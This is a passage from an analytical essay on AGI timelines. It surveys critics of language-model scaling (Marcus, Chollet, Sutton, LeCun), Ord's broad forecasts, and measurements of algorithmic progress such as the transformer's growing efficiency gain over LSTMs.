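It is unclear how much of this is still missing. A language model that writes and runs a Python program also combines a neural network with explicit symbols, and in 2025 Marcus argued that the success of such tools had vindicated him. If these tools count, companies have followed his advice for years without giving up language models, and his view is closer to Hassabis's than his tone suggests. If he means a system that stores most of its knowledge of the world in explicit form, nobody has built one that rivals a language model,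 and Cyc is a discouraging precedent.

Marcus has been more willing to say how long AGI will take at minimum than to predict when it will arrive. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not exist by the end of 2029. Early in 2026 he wrote that scaling had not led to AGI, as he had always said, and that spending trillions on data centres made no sense. He was right that scaling had not led to AGI, but this proves little, because even Amodei and Kokotajlo hadn't expected AGI by then.

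### Chollet and the cost of learning a skill

Chollet objects to judging intelligence by skill at all. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argues that developers can buy almost any amount of skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Intelligence, for him, is the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. Leaving out the technical detail, his measure is an average over many tasks of

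skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same strength at chess, one after 500 games and the other after 50 million, the first is far more intelligent. A language model that has read much of the internet scores poorly by this standard because it needed so much experience to acquire its skills.

If AGI is defined by the tasks a system can do, the number of examples it needed to learn them matters little wherever examples exist. It matters more for work that keeps producing new problems, such as AI research, on which the shortest timelines depend.

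Chollet proposes searching over programs instead. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and asks for the same change to a new grid. A program-searching system would try candidates such as "find the largest shape, mirror it, colour it red" and discard any that fail to reproduce the examples. This needs very little data, since two or three examples eliminate nearly all wrong programs, but it can need an impractical amount of computation. With 100 basic operations, there are 100^10, or 10^20, programs of ten steps. Chollet would use a neural network to guide the search. If the network narrows each step to three plausible operations, only 3^10, or about 59,000, programs remain. The system would also save useful pieces of programs for later problems. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the company Ndea in 2025 to build such a system.

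Chollet's proposal, like Marcus's, has become harder to distinguish from the industry's methods. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, Chollet suggested that the model's chains of reasoning amounted to a search over programs written in ordinary language. If he is right, companies obtained a crude form of what he had asked for by training a transformer differently.

Chollet is the clearest example of someone who rejects language models as a foundation but still has a short timeline. In 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that he had cut his estimate for AGI from about ten years to about five, or around 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a date twenty years later. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeats Chollet's charge that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, but he made it in 2024,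 before reasoning models existed.

### Sutton and learning from experience

According to Sutton, a language model learns what a person would say next, not what will happen next. When it acts and gets an unexpected result, its ordinary training does not make it learn from that result. He told Patel in September 2025 that such models have no real goal, and that without a goal, a system has no standard for judging an action right or wrong.

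The method behind his alternative, temporal-difference learning, fits on one line. An agent keeps an estimate V of how much reward it can expect from its present situation, and after every step it makes the update

V(now) ← V(now) + α × [reward + γ × V(next) − V(now)]

The term in square brackets is the surprise, or how much better or worse things look one step later. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ reduces the weight of rewards further in the future. The next step provides the correction, so nobody has to supply the right answer. For example, a commuter who meets a traffic jam five minutes after leaving can lower her opinion of leaving at that hour before she gets home.

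Sutton's proposed design, OaK, would learn in this way for as long as it runs. It would set itself smaller problems, learn a skill for each, learn what each skill does to the world, and use what it had learned to plan. He has pursued this research at the University of Alberta, and in 2023 he joined Keen Technologies, a start-up founded by the game programmer John Carmack.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards answers part of Sutton's complaint, since it gives a language model goals and corrects it based on results. But the model learns this way only during training, and Sutton wants learning to continue for life, which is difficult with current networks. He and his colleagues showed in 2024 that standard deep networks gradually lose their ability to learn if trained for long enough, though resetting a few little-used units helped. Experience is also slow to collect outside games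 and simulations. An agent running a company might find out whether a strategy worked only once every few years, unless thousands of copies could pool what they learned.

His published odds date from a 2015 talk, in which he gave a 25% chance of machines that rival human minds by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040, and a 10% chance that they never arrive. That forecast was bold before the transformer existed, but it would now fall somewhere in the middle of the range.

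### What the four would build instead

The proposals disagree about almost everything that an engineer would need to decide.

| | LeCun | Marcus | Chollet | Sutton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of learning | Video and other sensor data | Data, plus facts and rules that people supply | A few examples of each new task | The agent's own actions and their results |
| Form of knowledge | Continuous vectors | Symbols alongside networks | Short programs | Whatever the agent learns for itself |
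| Built-in knowledge | Little | A lot | A small core, such as objects and counting | As little as possible |
| Use for a language model | Handling language only | One component | Guiding the search | None |

LeCun advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning with a world model, except when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted, whereas Sutton considers reinforcement learning the basis of intelligence. Both agree that a mind needs to predict the consequences of its actions. But V-JEPA 2 learned mostly from videos that people chose to make, which by Sutton's standard are another record of human behaviour.

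LeCun also disagrees with Marcus and Chollet about where a system should search for answers. He told Manyika that it should search a continuous space of representations, not tokens or language. When a plan is represented as vectors, a computer can use calculus to find small changes that improve it. This doesn't work for programs, because changing one symbol can make a nearly correct program useless, so the computer has to try one candidate after another. However, a correct program is exact and works on inputs of any size.

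Sutton has long disagreed with Marcus about whether researchers should build their own knowledge into AI systems. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that such methods had repeatedly lost to general methods that used more computation. Supporters of scaling often quote the essay to defend language models, but Sutton thinks these models depend heavily on human knowledge and will lose to systems that learn from experience. By the same reasoning, he would expect Marcus's hand-supplied rules to fail too.

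These contradictions weaken the case for each replacement more than they weaken the case against language models. Four experienced researchers fault the same system for different reasons, which is some evidence that it lacks something. But they can't all be right about the remedy, and anyone who trusts Sutton's judgement has a reason to doubt the other three. The choice of replacement also affects when AGI would arrive. Marcus's and Chollet's designs can include a language model, so a company could test them with the models it already has. LeCun's and Sutton's would need different data and a long time to catch up, so Scott Alexander's estimate of a few months between paradigms does not fit them.

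### The AAAI survey

Many researchers share the doubt about scaling. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of the field, together with a survey of 475 people (AAAI, 2025). Of these, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

Journalists often report the result as more specific than it was. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* replaced "current AI approaches" with large language models. The original phrase also covers systems that learn from images, from robots or by reinforcement learning, so somebody who expected Sutton's methods to succeed with more computation could have answered "likely". It is also unclear what counts as scaling up. When companies enlarge a model, they also change its training and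 give it tools, so respondents had to decide for themselves whether a language model improved in these ways was still a current approach.

According to The Decoder, 67% of the respondents worked in academia and 53% were in North America. Van der Weij puts the share from companies at 19%. University researchers rarely see unreleased models, and their careers depend on there being new ideas to find. Company researchers see more of these models, but they have a financial interest in current methods being enough. The sample may therefore overrepresent doubters, though probably not by enough to explain the 76% majority.

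The survey's age is a bigger problem. The report's panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new and METR had not yet measured a model with a time horizon of two hours. The survey is good evidence of what a largely academic group believed then, but some of them may well have changed their minds since.

The 76% figure also doesn't indicate when AGI will come. Hassabis leans towards thinking AGI needs something new, yet in January 2026 he expected it in five to ten years, according to Fortune (2026), and by October he expected it in two to three years. He could have answered "unlikely" both times. Chollet, who expects AGI around 2030, could have given the same answer. LeCun would have given it too, and he doesn't expect human-level AI before 2031.

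## The view that the number of missing steps is unknown

Hassabis thinks AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs, and LeCun, Marcus, Chollet and Sutton each favor an alternative design. Others doubt that anybody can count the missing steps. Some of these doubters decline to name a date, while others give a range so wide that its midpoint is of little use.

### The ladder of generality

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor treat generality as a matter of degree. In a June 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they measure it by how much effort it takes to get a computer to do a new task. Each major advance has reduced that effort, and they call the series the ladder of generality. For example, suppose a company wants to sort letters of complaint into urgent and routine:

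| Technology | What people must do to get the letters sorted |
|---|---|
| Special-purpose machine | Build a machine for the job |
| Programmable computer | Write rules covering every kind of letter |
| Early machine learning | Decide which features of a letter matter, then label thousands of examples |
| Deep learning | Label thousands of examples and let the network find the features |
| Pretrained model | Label a much smaller number of examples |
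| Language model trained to follow instructions | Ask for it in a sentence |

Narayanan and Kapoor think an unknown number of steps remain before AI can do any economically valuable job as well as any human. They say that researchers at each step have been terrible at predicting how far the current method would go, what would come next, and when.

Their own essay is a fair example. They thought that language models might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left or might already have reached the end. Less than three months later, OpenAI released o1, and reinforcement learning became a new way to improve the models. They had partly foreseen this step, since the essay named programming as a field where models might learn from data they generated themselves, but they expected such fields to be exceptions.

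Scott Alexander counts o1's extended reasoning as a separate step, but someone else could call it a better way to train the same model. If people can't agree on how many steps have already been taken, they can't estimate very exactly how many remain.

Narayanan and Kapoor do claim to know that at least one step is missing, since they see "virtually no chance" that scaling alone will produce AGI. They argue that scaling laws predict only how well a model guesses the next word, and that no comparable law predicts which new abilities will follow. They also warn that a trend line doesn't show when it is about to flatten. Processor clock speeds rose for decades until the 2000s, when manufacturers decided that further increases cost too much and achieved too little. This is a good reason to distrust a long extrapolation, but it doesn't justify near-certainty that it will fail.

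### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an older version of this objection. In a 1965 paper for RAND, he observed that AI projects tended to begin with a quick success on a simple problem and then stall. Researchers had taken the early success as proof that their approach was right. Dreyfus later called this mistake the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards a moon landing.

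Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, revived the objection in her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*. She pointed out that people had greeted the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps towards general intelligence. She argued that success at a narrow task need not be part of a continuous path to general intelligence.

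The objection is logically sound, because the monkey's height rises steadily until it reaches the top of the tree, but it fits Deep Blue much better than today's models. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas a single language model can translate, write software and do original mathematics. *From AGI to ASI* cites AI results from autumn 2026 that include a proof, written in the proof-checking language Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones.

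A defender of Dreyfus can answer that proofs are easy to check, so these results only take the present method further without showing that it can reach general intelligence. That answer could excuse any result unless the defender names something the method will not achieve. Narayanan did so in his July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* He said that language models seemed nowhere near the "Eureka moments" in which scientists connect apparently unrelated fields, though he called his explanation a hypothesis that needed testing. The mathematical results of that autumn make his claim harder to defend, at least in mathematics. They are much weaker evidence about creativity in fields where answers can't be checked automatically.

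### Evolutions and paradigm shifts

Some missing steps may be easier to foresee than others. *From AGI to ASI* uses "evolutions" for changes that a large research community is already pursuing with the biggest models, such as continual learning, working memory and much longer context. It uses "paradigm shifts" for larger changes, such as a completely new architecture or a new procedure for setting the weights, and calls predicting them "near impossible". Its speculative examples include artificial neurons that communicate in pulses, as brain cells do, and models that learn by reinforcement instead of starting with text.

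This distinction depends partly on how many people are working on an idea, and it doesn't match the distinction between old and new architectures. The paper discusses Mamba among the evolutions, although Mamba is, strictly speaking, a new architecture. It processes text without attention, so its computation grows in proportion to the text's length instead of the square of the length. An ordinary transformer that learned by reinforcement from the start would keep the old architecture, yet it would count as a paradigm shift under the paper's definition. World models appear under both headings, so LeCun's proposal could go under either.

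In the paper, the Google DeepMind researchers see fairly broad agreement that today's methods are insufficient for AGI. They think some evolutions will be necessary, but they do not say that AGI needs a paradigm shift. They discuss such shifts mainly as a route from AGI to superintelligence, so they are not describing AGI forecasts when they write "near impossible". If evolutions are enough, forecasters can at least track whether the work is succeeding.

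### When AI changes the economy

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion left no doubt that it worked and whose use had immediate effects. They expect no such moment for AGI. Even after AI became capable, companies would have to build products, retrain staff and reorganise, and governments would have to change laws, which could take decades.

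Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners first replaced the central steam engine with an electric power source and changed nothing else, which brought little benefit. According to *What will be left for us to work on?*, it took 40 years to work out that electricity could deliver power wherever a factory needed it, so owners could rearrange the whole building around an assembly line. Narayanan thinks this kind of reorganisation has barely begun for AI, even in software engineering.

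Reliability is one of the obstacles. An agent that always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks is useful for those tasks, but an agent that has a 30% chance of failing at any task needs constant supervision. Most tests give both agents the same score. Narayanan's team measured this difference in models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

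He also thinks that AGI has, in one sense, already arrived, because today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved. In the same talk, he said that humanlike AI was still a very long way off. Both claims can be true because the first is about what existing models could do for the economy and the second is about abilities they lack.

One weakness of the electricity comparison is that an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. Sarma and colleagues report the argument that highly capable AI could adapt to each organisation and solve many of its own deployment problems. That seems likely to speed up office work more than medicine, where clinical trials take years no matter how capable the drug's designer is. The deployment delay also matters little for some milestones. An Automated Coder needs only one AI company to adopt it, and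 that company will have built it for its own use.

### RAND's three groups

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues sorts forecasters into three groups:

| Group | Main belief | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Present architectures, more computation and AI-assisted research will be enough | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Paradigm-shift advocates | Deep learning is a sound foundation but needs more than scaling | AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, or for some the 2050s or later |
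| Economic sceptics | Capable AI will not quickly transform the economy | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

Only the disagreement between scaling maximalists and paradigm-shift advocates concerns how to build AGI. Sarma and colleagues suggest testing it by seeing whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle truly new kinds of problem. An economic sceptic might already expect AGI by 2030, so even a clear success would not refute their view. They would look instead at evidence such as a Danish study that found minimal economic effects from AI up to early 2024. Such studies provide little evidence about architecture, and this one's data predate the recent coding agents.

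The groups' beliefs distinguish them more reliably than their predicted dates do. Hassabis and Chollet both think AGI needs more than scaling, but their dates are similar to those of the scaling maximalists. Narayanan and Kapoor fit two groups because they expect both missing steps and slow adoption. Someone who doesn't know whether scaling will be enough fits none of the groups.

### Ord's broad timelines

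The philosopher Toby Ord is in that last position, but he still gives a forecast in *Broad timelines* (Ord, 2026). His median for "transformative AI" is 2038. He loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, which leaves a 10% chance that it arrives before about 2029 and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century or never happens.

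He puts about a one-in-five chance on the first five years. His forecast therefore puts roughly 10% on the first three years, 10% on the next two, 30% on the following seven and 40% on the 88 years after that. The most likely years are probably around 2030, well before his median, and after 2038 the probability averages less than half a percentage point a year.

Ord has two reasons for such a wide range. The first is that well-informed people disagree, so anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that most of the others are wrong. The second is that many of those people have wide forecasts themselves. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matched top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive within a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. He put 28% of the probability in the current American presidential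 term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Planning only for the most likely term would have meant ignoring nearly two-thirds of the probability.

Disagreement is a good reason for a wide forecast, but where the middle should be depends on whose opinions count and how much. Ord's threshold is also vague. A commenter on the essay objected that people could argue for years about whether AI was able to take over. Ord replied that a precise threshold, such as automating 99% of remote jobs, would make forecasters worry about the last 1%, which has little to do with how long humanity has to prepare.

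### What a wide forecast implies for planning

Ord warns against two ways of misusing uncertainty. Officials may choose whichever plausible date for AGI suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. They may also wait for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until it is too late to do much. He wants governments, universities and civil society to do more to prepare for AGI arriving early.

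His advice to people who already work on AI risk is nearly the opposite, because he thinks they may be neglecting slower projects. A book takes about five years to have an effect, so if there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The same reasoning supports some doctorates, new organisations and new research fields. Plans for 2035 should also depend less on who runs the leading companies and governments now, since much of that will have changed.

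The 80% figure is only as reliable as the forecast behind it. One commenter gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years. If that made the book useless, the book would keep only half its expected value. The commenter also argued that work done for an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work done for a late arrival is less likely to help if it comes early. Ord partly agrees, since he thinks work done now is worth more because fewer people are doing it. He still guesses that someone whose best project takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time.

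### Uncertainty works in both directions

People often cite the field's poor forecasting record as a reason to expect AGI to arrive late. Readers of the ladder essay objected in the comments at AI Snake Oil that experts had also failed to foresee how good language models would become, and that most forecasting errors since the deep learning revolution had underestimated progress. If nobody knows how many steps are missing, the number may be small, or current work may supply them all.

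Suppose somebody gives a 25% chance that the work already under way is enough. If it is, they give a 60% chance of AGI within five years, and otherwise they give 10%. Their overall chance of AGI within five years is

0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 22.5%

To get below 5% while keeping the 60%, they would have to put the chance that present work is enough below one in twelve, even if they thought AGI within five years was otherwise impossible. That may be reasonable, but it requires evidence that something difficult is missing, and not knowing how many steps are missing is not such evidence.

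The same reasoning rules out high confidence in an early date. Ord quotes Dario Amodei's statement from early 2025 that AI resembling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. To say that, Amodei had to be nearly sure that no missing step would take long and that nothing else would cause a long delay.

However, ignorance alone does not determine a forecast. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next hundred years, it has a 5% chance of arriving in the next five. If the probability is instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100 years, so that a wait of 1 to 10 years is as likely as a wait of 10 to 100, AGI has a 35% chance of arriving between one and five years from now. Either assumption could express ignorance, so choosing between them requires evidence about how AI has advanced.

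## How much past progress came from new architectures

The best evidence about how AI has advanced comes from language models, because researchers have tested them on the same texts for more than a decade. Researchers compare methods by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the computation needed for the same performance. If an LSTM needs 3 × 10^18 operations to reach a certain loss and a transformer needs 10^18, the transformer has a gain of 3x. In general, a new method has a gain of f(C) if it does as well with C ÷ f(C) operations as the old method does with C. The gain can depend on C, so a change that saves half the computation in a small experiment may save 99% in a large training run.

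"Method" here covers everything except the amount of computation. A company can make a large gain by choosing better training text or dividing its budget better, without changing the architecture.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all with results on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They fitted a scaling law in which loss depends on a model's size and on the amount of text it learns from, and they assumed that better methods make both count for more each year:

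effective size = actual size × e^(g × years)

In the best fit, the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues put the resulting total reduction at about 22,000x, which takes 14.4 halvings, or a little under ten years at that rate.

The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the halving time of about 5 to 14 months. Over the same period, a 14-month halving time gives a total gain of about 300x, while a 5-month one gives about 8,000,000x. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a criticism that the total may be ten times too high, because the models with the newest methods tended to use the most computation, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

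Even at 22,000x, algorithms contributed less than computation, which grew about ten-millionfold over roughly the same decade.

The formula also assumes steady improvement. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the scaling exponents differed between architectures or changed over time, and these fitted the data almost as well. Published results alone therefore couldn't show whether researchers had made many small improvements or a few large ones.

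### What small improvements add up to

Gundlach and colleagues took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each main operation in a layer instead of after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW, which adapts the size of each weight's adjustments, in place of a simpler training algorithm | 1.67x |
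| A newer way of telling the network where each token stands in the text | 1.44x |
| A newer non-linear function | 1.17x |
| Different schedules for shrinking the adjustments during training | Under 1.05x |

The combined effect of these changes was smaller than their separate effects implied. When Gundlach and colleagues returned four components of a modern transformer to roughly their 2017 form, they measured a 1.33x loss of efficiency, while the separate results implied 3.55x. For all the changes since the LSTM, they measured 7.9x, while the separate results implied 21.7x. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car would run worse than a real Model T because nothing else in it was built for that engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Multiplying the gains claimed in separate papers exaggerates total progress in the same way.

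The researchers could not easily test some improvements at this size, so they took estimates from other papers: 2x for mixtures of experts, up to 3x for better text and about 1.6x for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplied by 7.9, these come to about 76x, which leaves 290x unexplained.

### The transformer's growing lead

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extending the fitted curves to 2017 training budgets raises the ratio to about 77, close to the 60x gain that Ho and colleagues had attributed to the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

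The saving from the small improvements, by contrast, stayed about the same at every size tested, because the modern transformer and the one with 2017-style components had nearly the same scaling exponent.

The researchers found one other gain that grows with scale, which came from correcting how computation is split between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended spending most of any extra computation on a larger model. Under their rule, a company with ten times the computation would make its model 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. The earlier rule was only slightly inefficient at first but became more so as computing budgets rose.

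Extrapolating to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations gives this account of the whole period:

| Change | Gain | Power of ten | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352x | 2.55 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7x | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted, including 2x for mixtures of experts | 2.6x | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 3.53 | 100% |

The shares are calculated with logarithms because gains multiply. If one invention brings a 10x gain and the next brings another 10x, the total is 100x and each gets a half share. The transformer and the better balance together account for 88% of the gain on this scale. The total measured gain is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues estimated. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better text, better tokens and many minor improvements might explain the difference.

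Only the first row is a change of architecture in the sense most people mean. Mixtures of experts also change the network's design, and counting them brings the architectural share to about 80%.

That is 80% of the algorithmic gain, which was the smaller part of progress. Computation grew by about seven powers of ten, and algorithms added another 3.5. The transformer contributed about 2.5 of those 10.5 powers, roughly a quarter. The computation used for notable models was growing 4.1-fold a year, so a 352-fold saving equaled a little over four years of growth. Without the transformer, companies might have matched the losses of 2023's models around 2027, if investors had kept paying for larger LSTMs. The delay would probably have been longer, because LSTMs also make poorer use of modern chips.

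### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest of these experiments used around 10^17 operations, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate the curves to about 100,000 times as many. Small errors in the exponents therefore change the total greatly. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% narrower or wider than measured, and the curves still matched the results at 10^16 operations, the total would range from 485x to 35,860x. The transformer and the better balance account for most of the gain across that range, so the finding that a few changes dominated is more reliable than the size of the total.

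LSTMs might also have scaled better in this comparison if they had been tuned as carefully as transformers. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs.

However, the study may underestimate mixtures of experts. It treats their gain as 2x at any size, but *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two papers with much larger figures. One reports a gain of 7x at 10^22 operations and the other 20x at 10^20, and in both the gain keeps growing with computation. Replacing 2x with 7x would raise the study's total from 3,360x to about 11,800x and close most of the gap with Ho and colleagues. The transformer's share would fall to about 63%, but the two architectural changes together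 would still supply more than 80%.

### Why one invention can look like many

Suppose a company switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018, when the gain over LSTMs at its budget is 10x, and then changes only its budget. By 2025 it is training much larger models, for which the gain is 100x. Anyone who compares its models with LSTMs will conclude that its algorithms improved tenfold in seven years, or 39% a year, although they did not change.

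Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses an example like this to explain the eight-month halving time. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example from their own results, using a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with increasing amounts of compute. The efficiency gain of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2x.

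Some forecasts assume that algorithms will keep improving at their past rate. If much of that improvement came from using the transformer at larger and larger scale, it depends on compute budgets continuing to grow. A chip shortage would then slow both algorithmic progress and growth in compute, and a forecast that treats the two as independent would underestimate the slowdown.

Gains that grow with scale may also affect how researchers find new designs, since an invention that looks useless in a small experiment may be hard to miss in a large one. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the transformer until 2026, even a badly built version would beat an LSTM so clearly that people would notice. But early tests of an idea are usually small, and companies try few untested ideas in their largest runs.

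Sam Altman's bet on another gain as large as the transformer's over the LSTM is vague because the size of that gain depends on scale. It would be about 8x at the scale of a university experiment and several hundred times at a 2023 company's budget.

### Progress since the transformer

Byrnes divides the improvements since 2018 into five kinds. He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm, such as mixtures of experts, have improved efficiency by less than 10x, or about 30% a year, not counting the transformer itself or the Chinchilla correction. Other changes made it practical to process long texts, which he thinks is important but cannot quantify. Engineers have also optimized training for particular chips, but these gains are limited because no chip can be more than 100% busy. Better data has also helped, including text written by paid experts or by larger models. Finally, some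 changes gave models new abilities instead of making training more efficient, and he puts reinforcement learning in this group.

He checks this against nanochat, a small language model that Andrej Karpathy published with its training code. It matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. By Karpathy's figures, GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73, a saving of about 600x in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this might break down as follows:

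6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (data) = 600

The individual factors are guesses, and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model. If his figure for hardware is about right, better methods and data made this level of performance 100 times cheaper. Both models are transformers, so people evidently found a large saving without replacing the architecture.

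Company leaders describe much faster improvement. Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that better algorithms and more efficient use of hardware contributed about 4x a year. He described many discoveries that contribute around 1.2x, some that contribute 2x and a rare few that contribute 10x. Byrnes calculates that this view implies at least 3,000x over seven years. He can't find a gain that large in the public record, and he suspects that some gains are counted twice. For example, when a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity it uses might drop from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then bring the share back to 60%, they may call this a 1.5x algorithmic gain, although the growth of computation already includes it.

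Yearly estimates of algorithmic progress probably double-count growth in computing budgets only slightly. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies compare each new model with the previous year's methods, not with LSTMs. In his hypothetical example, a company uses 10^25 operations in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026, and the old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model. The measured gain is 3.3x, but it would have been 2.5x if the company had tested its new methods at the 2025 budget. Budget growth inflates this yearly figure much less than it inflates a comparison across ten years. If companies really measure gains of 4x or more in this way, most of the gain must come from recent work.

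### When better models have the same loss

The studies by Ho et al. and Gundlach et al. stop in 2023 and measure only pretraining loss, so they leave out most of what reinforcement learning has added. Jared Kaplan, who helped write the 2020 training recipe and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that outperformed every earlier model.

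According to a discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that it covers "most" models and that the largest may have used more. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023. If those estimates are right, some of the leading models of 2026 used less than five times as much computation as GPT-4, too small an increase to explain much of the difference between them.

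Kaplan also compares models whose pretraining loss is nearly the same. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures from his article, with scores on an index of general capability:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than either but still scores below o3. The most obvious difference is that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length. Epoch AI likewise attributes the recent acceleration in capabilities to reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models helped about as much as a 10x increase in pretraining computation, although these models also cost more to run.

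The gain from reinforcement learning may also depend on scale. Forethought notes that a model has to succeed at a problem sometimes before training can reward its successes, so the method works badly on models that are too weak. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the transformer's gain grows with scale, but nobody has done the same for reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's statement is compatible with the finding that computation contributed more than algorithms up to 2023, because he is writing about a later period and about abilities rather than loss. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimates that algorithms now account for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress. Neither figure shows how much of the algorithmic progress comes from network design, and reinforcement learning, the clearest recent example of such progress, did not change that design. Pretraining loss has also fallen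 faster since early 2026, but companies have not said whether new designs contributed.

This record gives mixed support to the idea that AI advances through a series of architectures. The transformer, the only full replacement of an architecture in the record, contributed more than all the other measured improvements in pretraining methods combined. But it is only one case, and the later advances in reasoning and coding came mostly from other kinds of work. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend on fundamentally new architectures because small refinements add so little. That would follow if refinements were the only alternative, but their study leaves out reinforcement learning and does not test better data, the two alternatives that seem to have mattered most since.

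### What has been tried in place of attention

Most attempts to replace the transformer begin with the cost of attention, which requires a model to store a key and a value for every earlier token. Linear attention avoids this by removing the exponential from the formula for the weights. The weighted sum of values can then be rearranged:

(q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂ + … = q·(k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + …)

Each product kv on the right is a table containing every entry of the key multiplied by every entry of the value. The total in brackets doesn't depend on the query, so the model can add each new token's product to it and discard the token's key and value. If keys and values have 128 entries each, the total has 16,384 entries, however long the text is. Ordinary attention has to store 256 numbers per token, or 25.6 million for a text of 100,000 tokens, and it does this many times in every layer.

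Linear attention thus has a fixed-size memory like the LSTM's, but chips can train it in parallel. State-space models, whose mathematics comes from control theory, also combine a fixed-size memory with parallel training. The best known is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023. The Frontair View's *The Transformer Isn't Dead — Its Monopoly Is* reports that a Mamba model with 3 billion parameters beat transformers of the same size and matched some twice as large.

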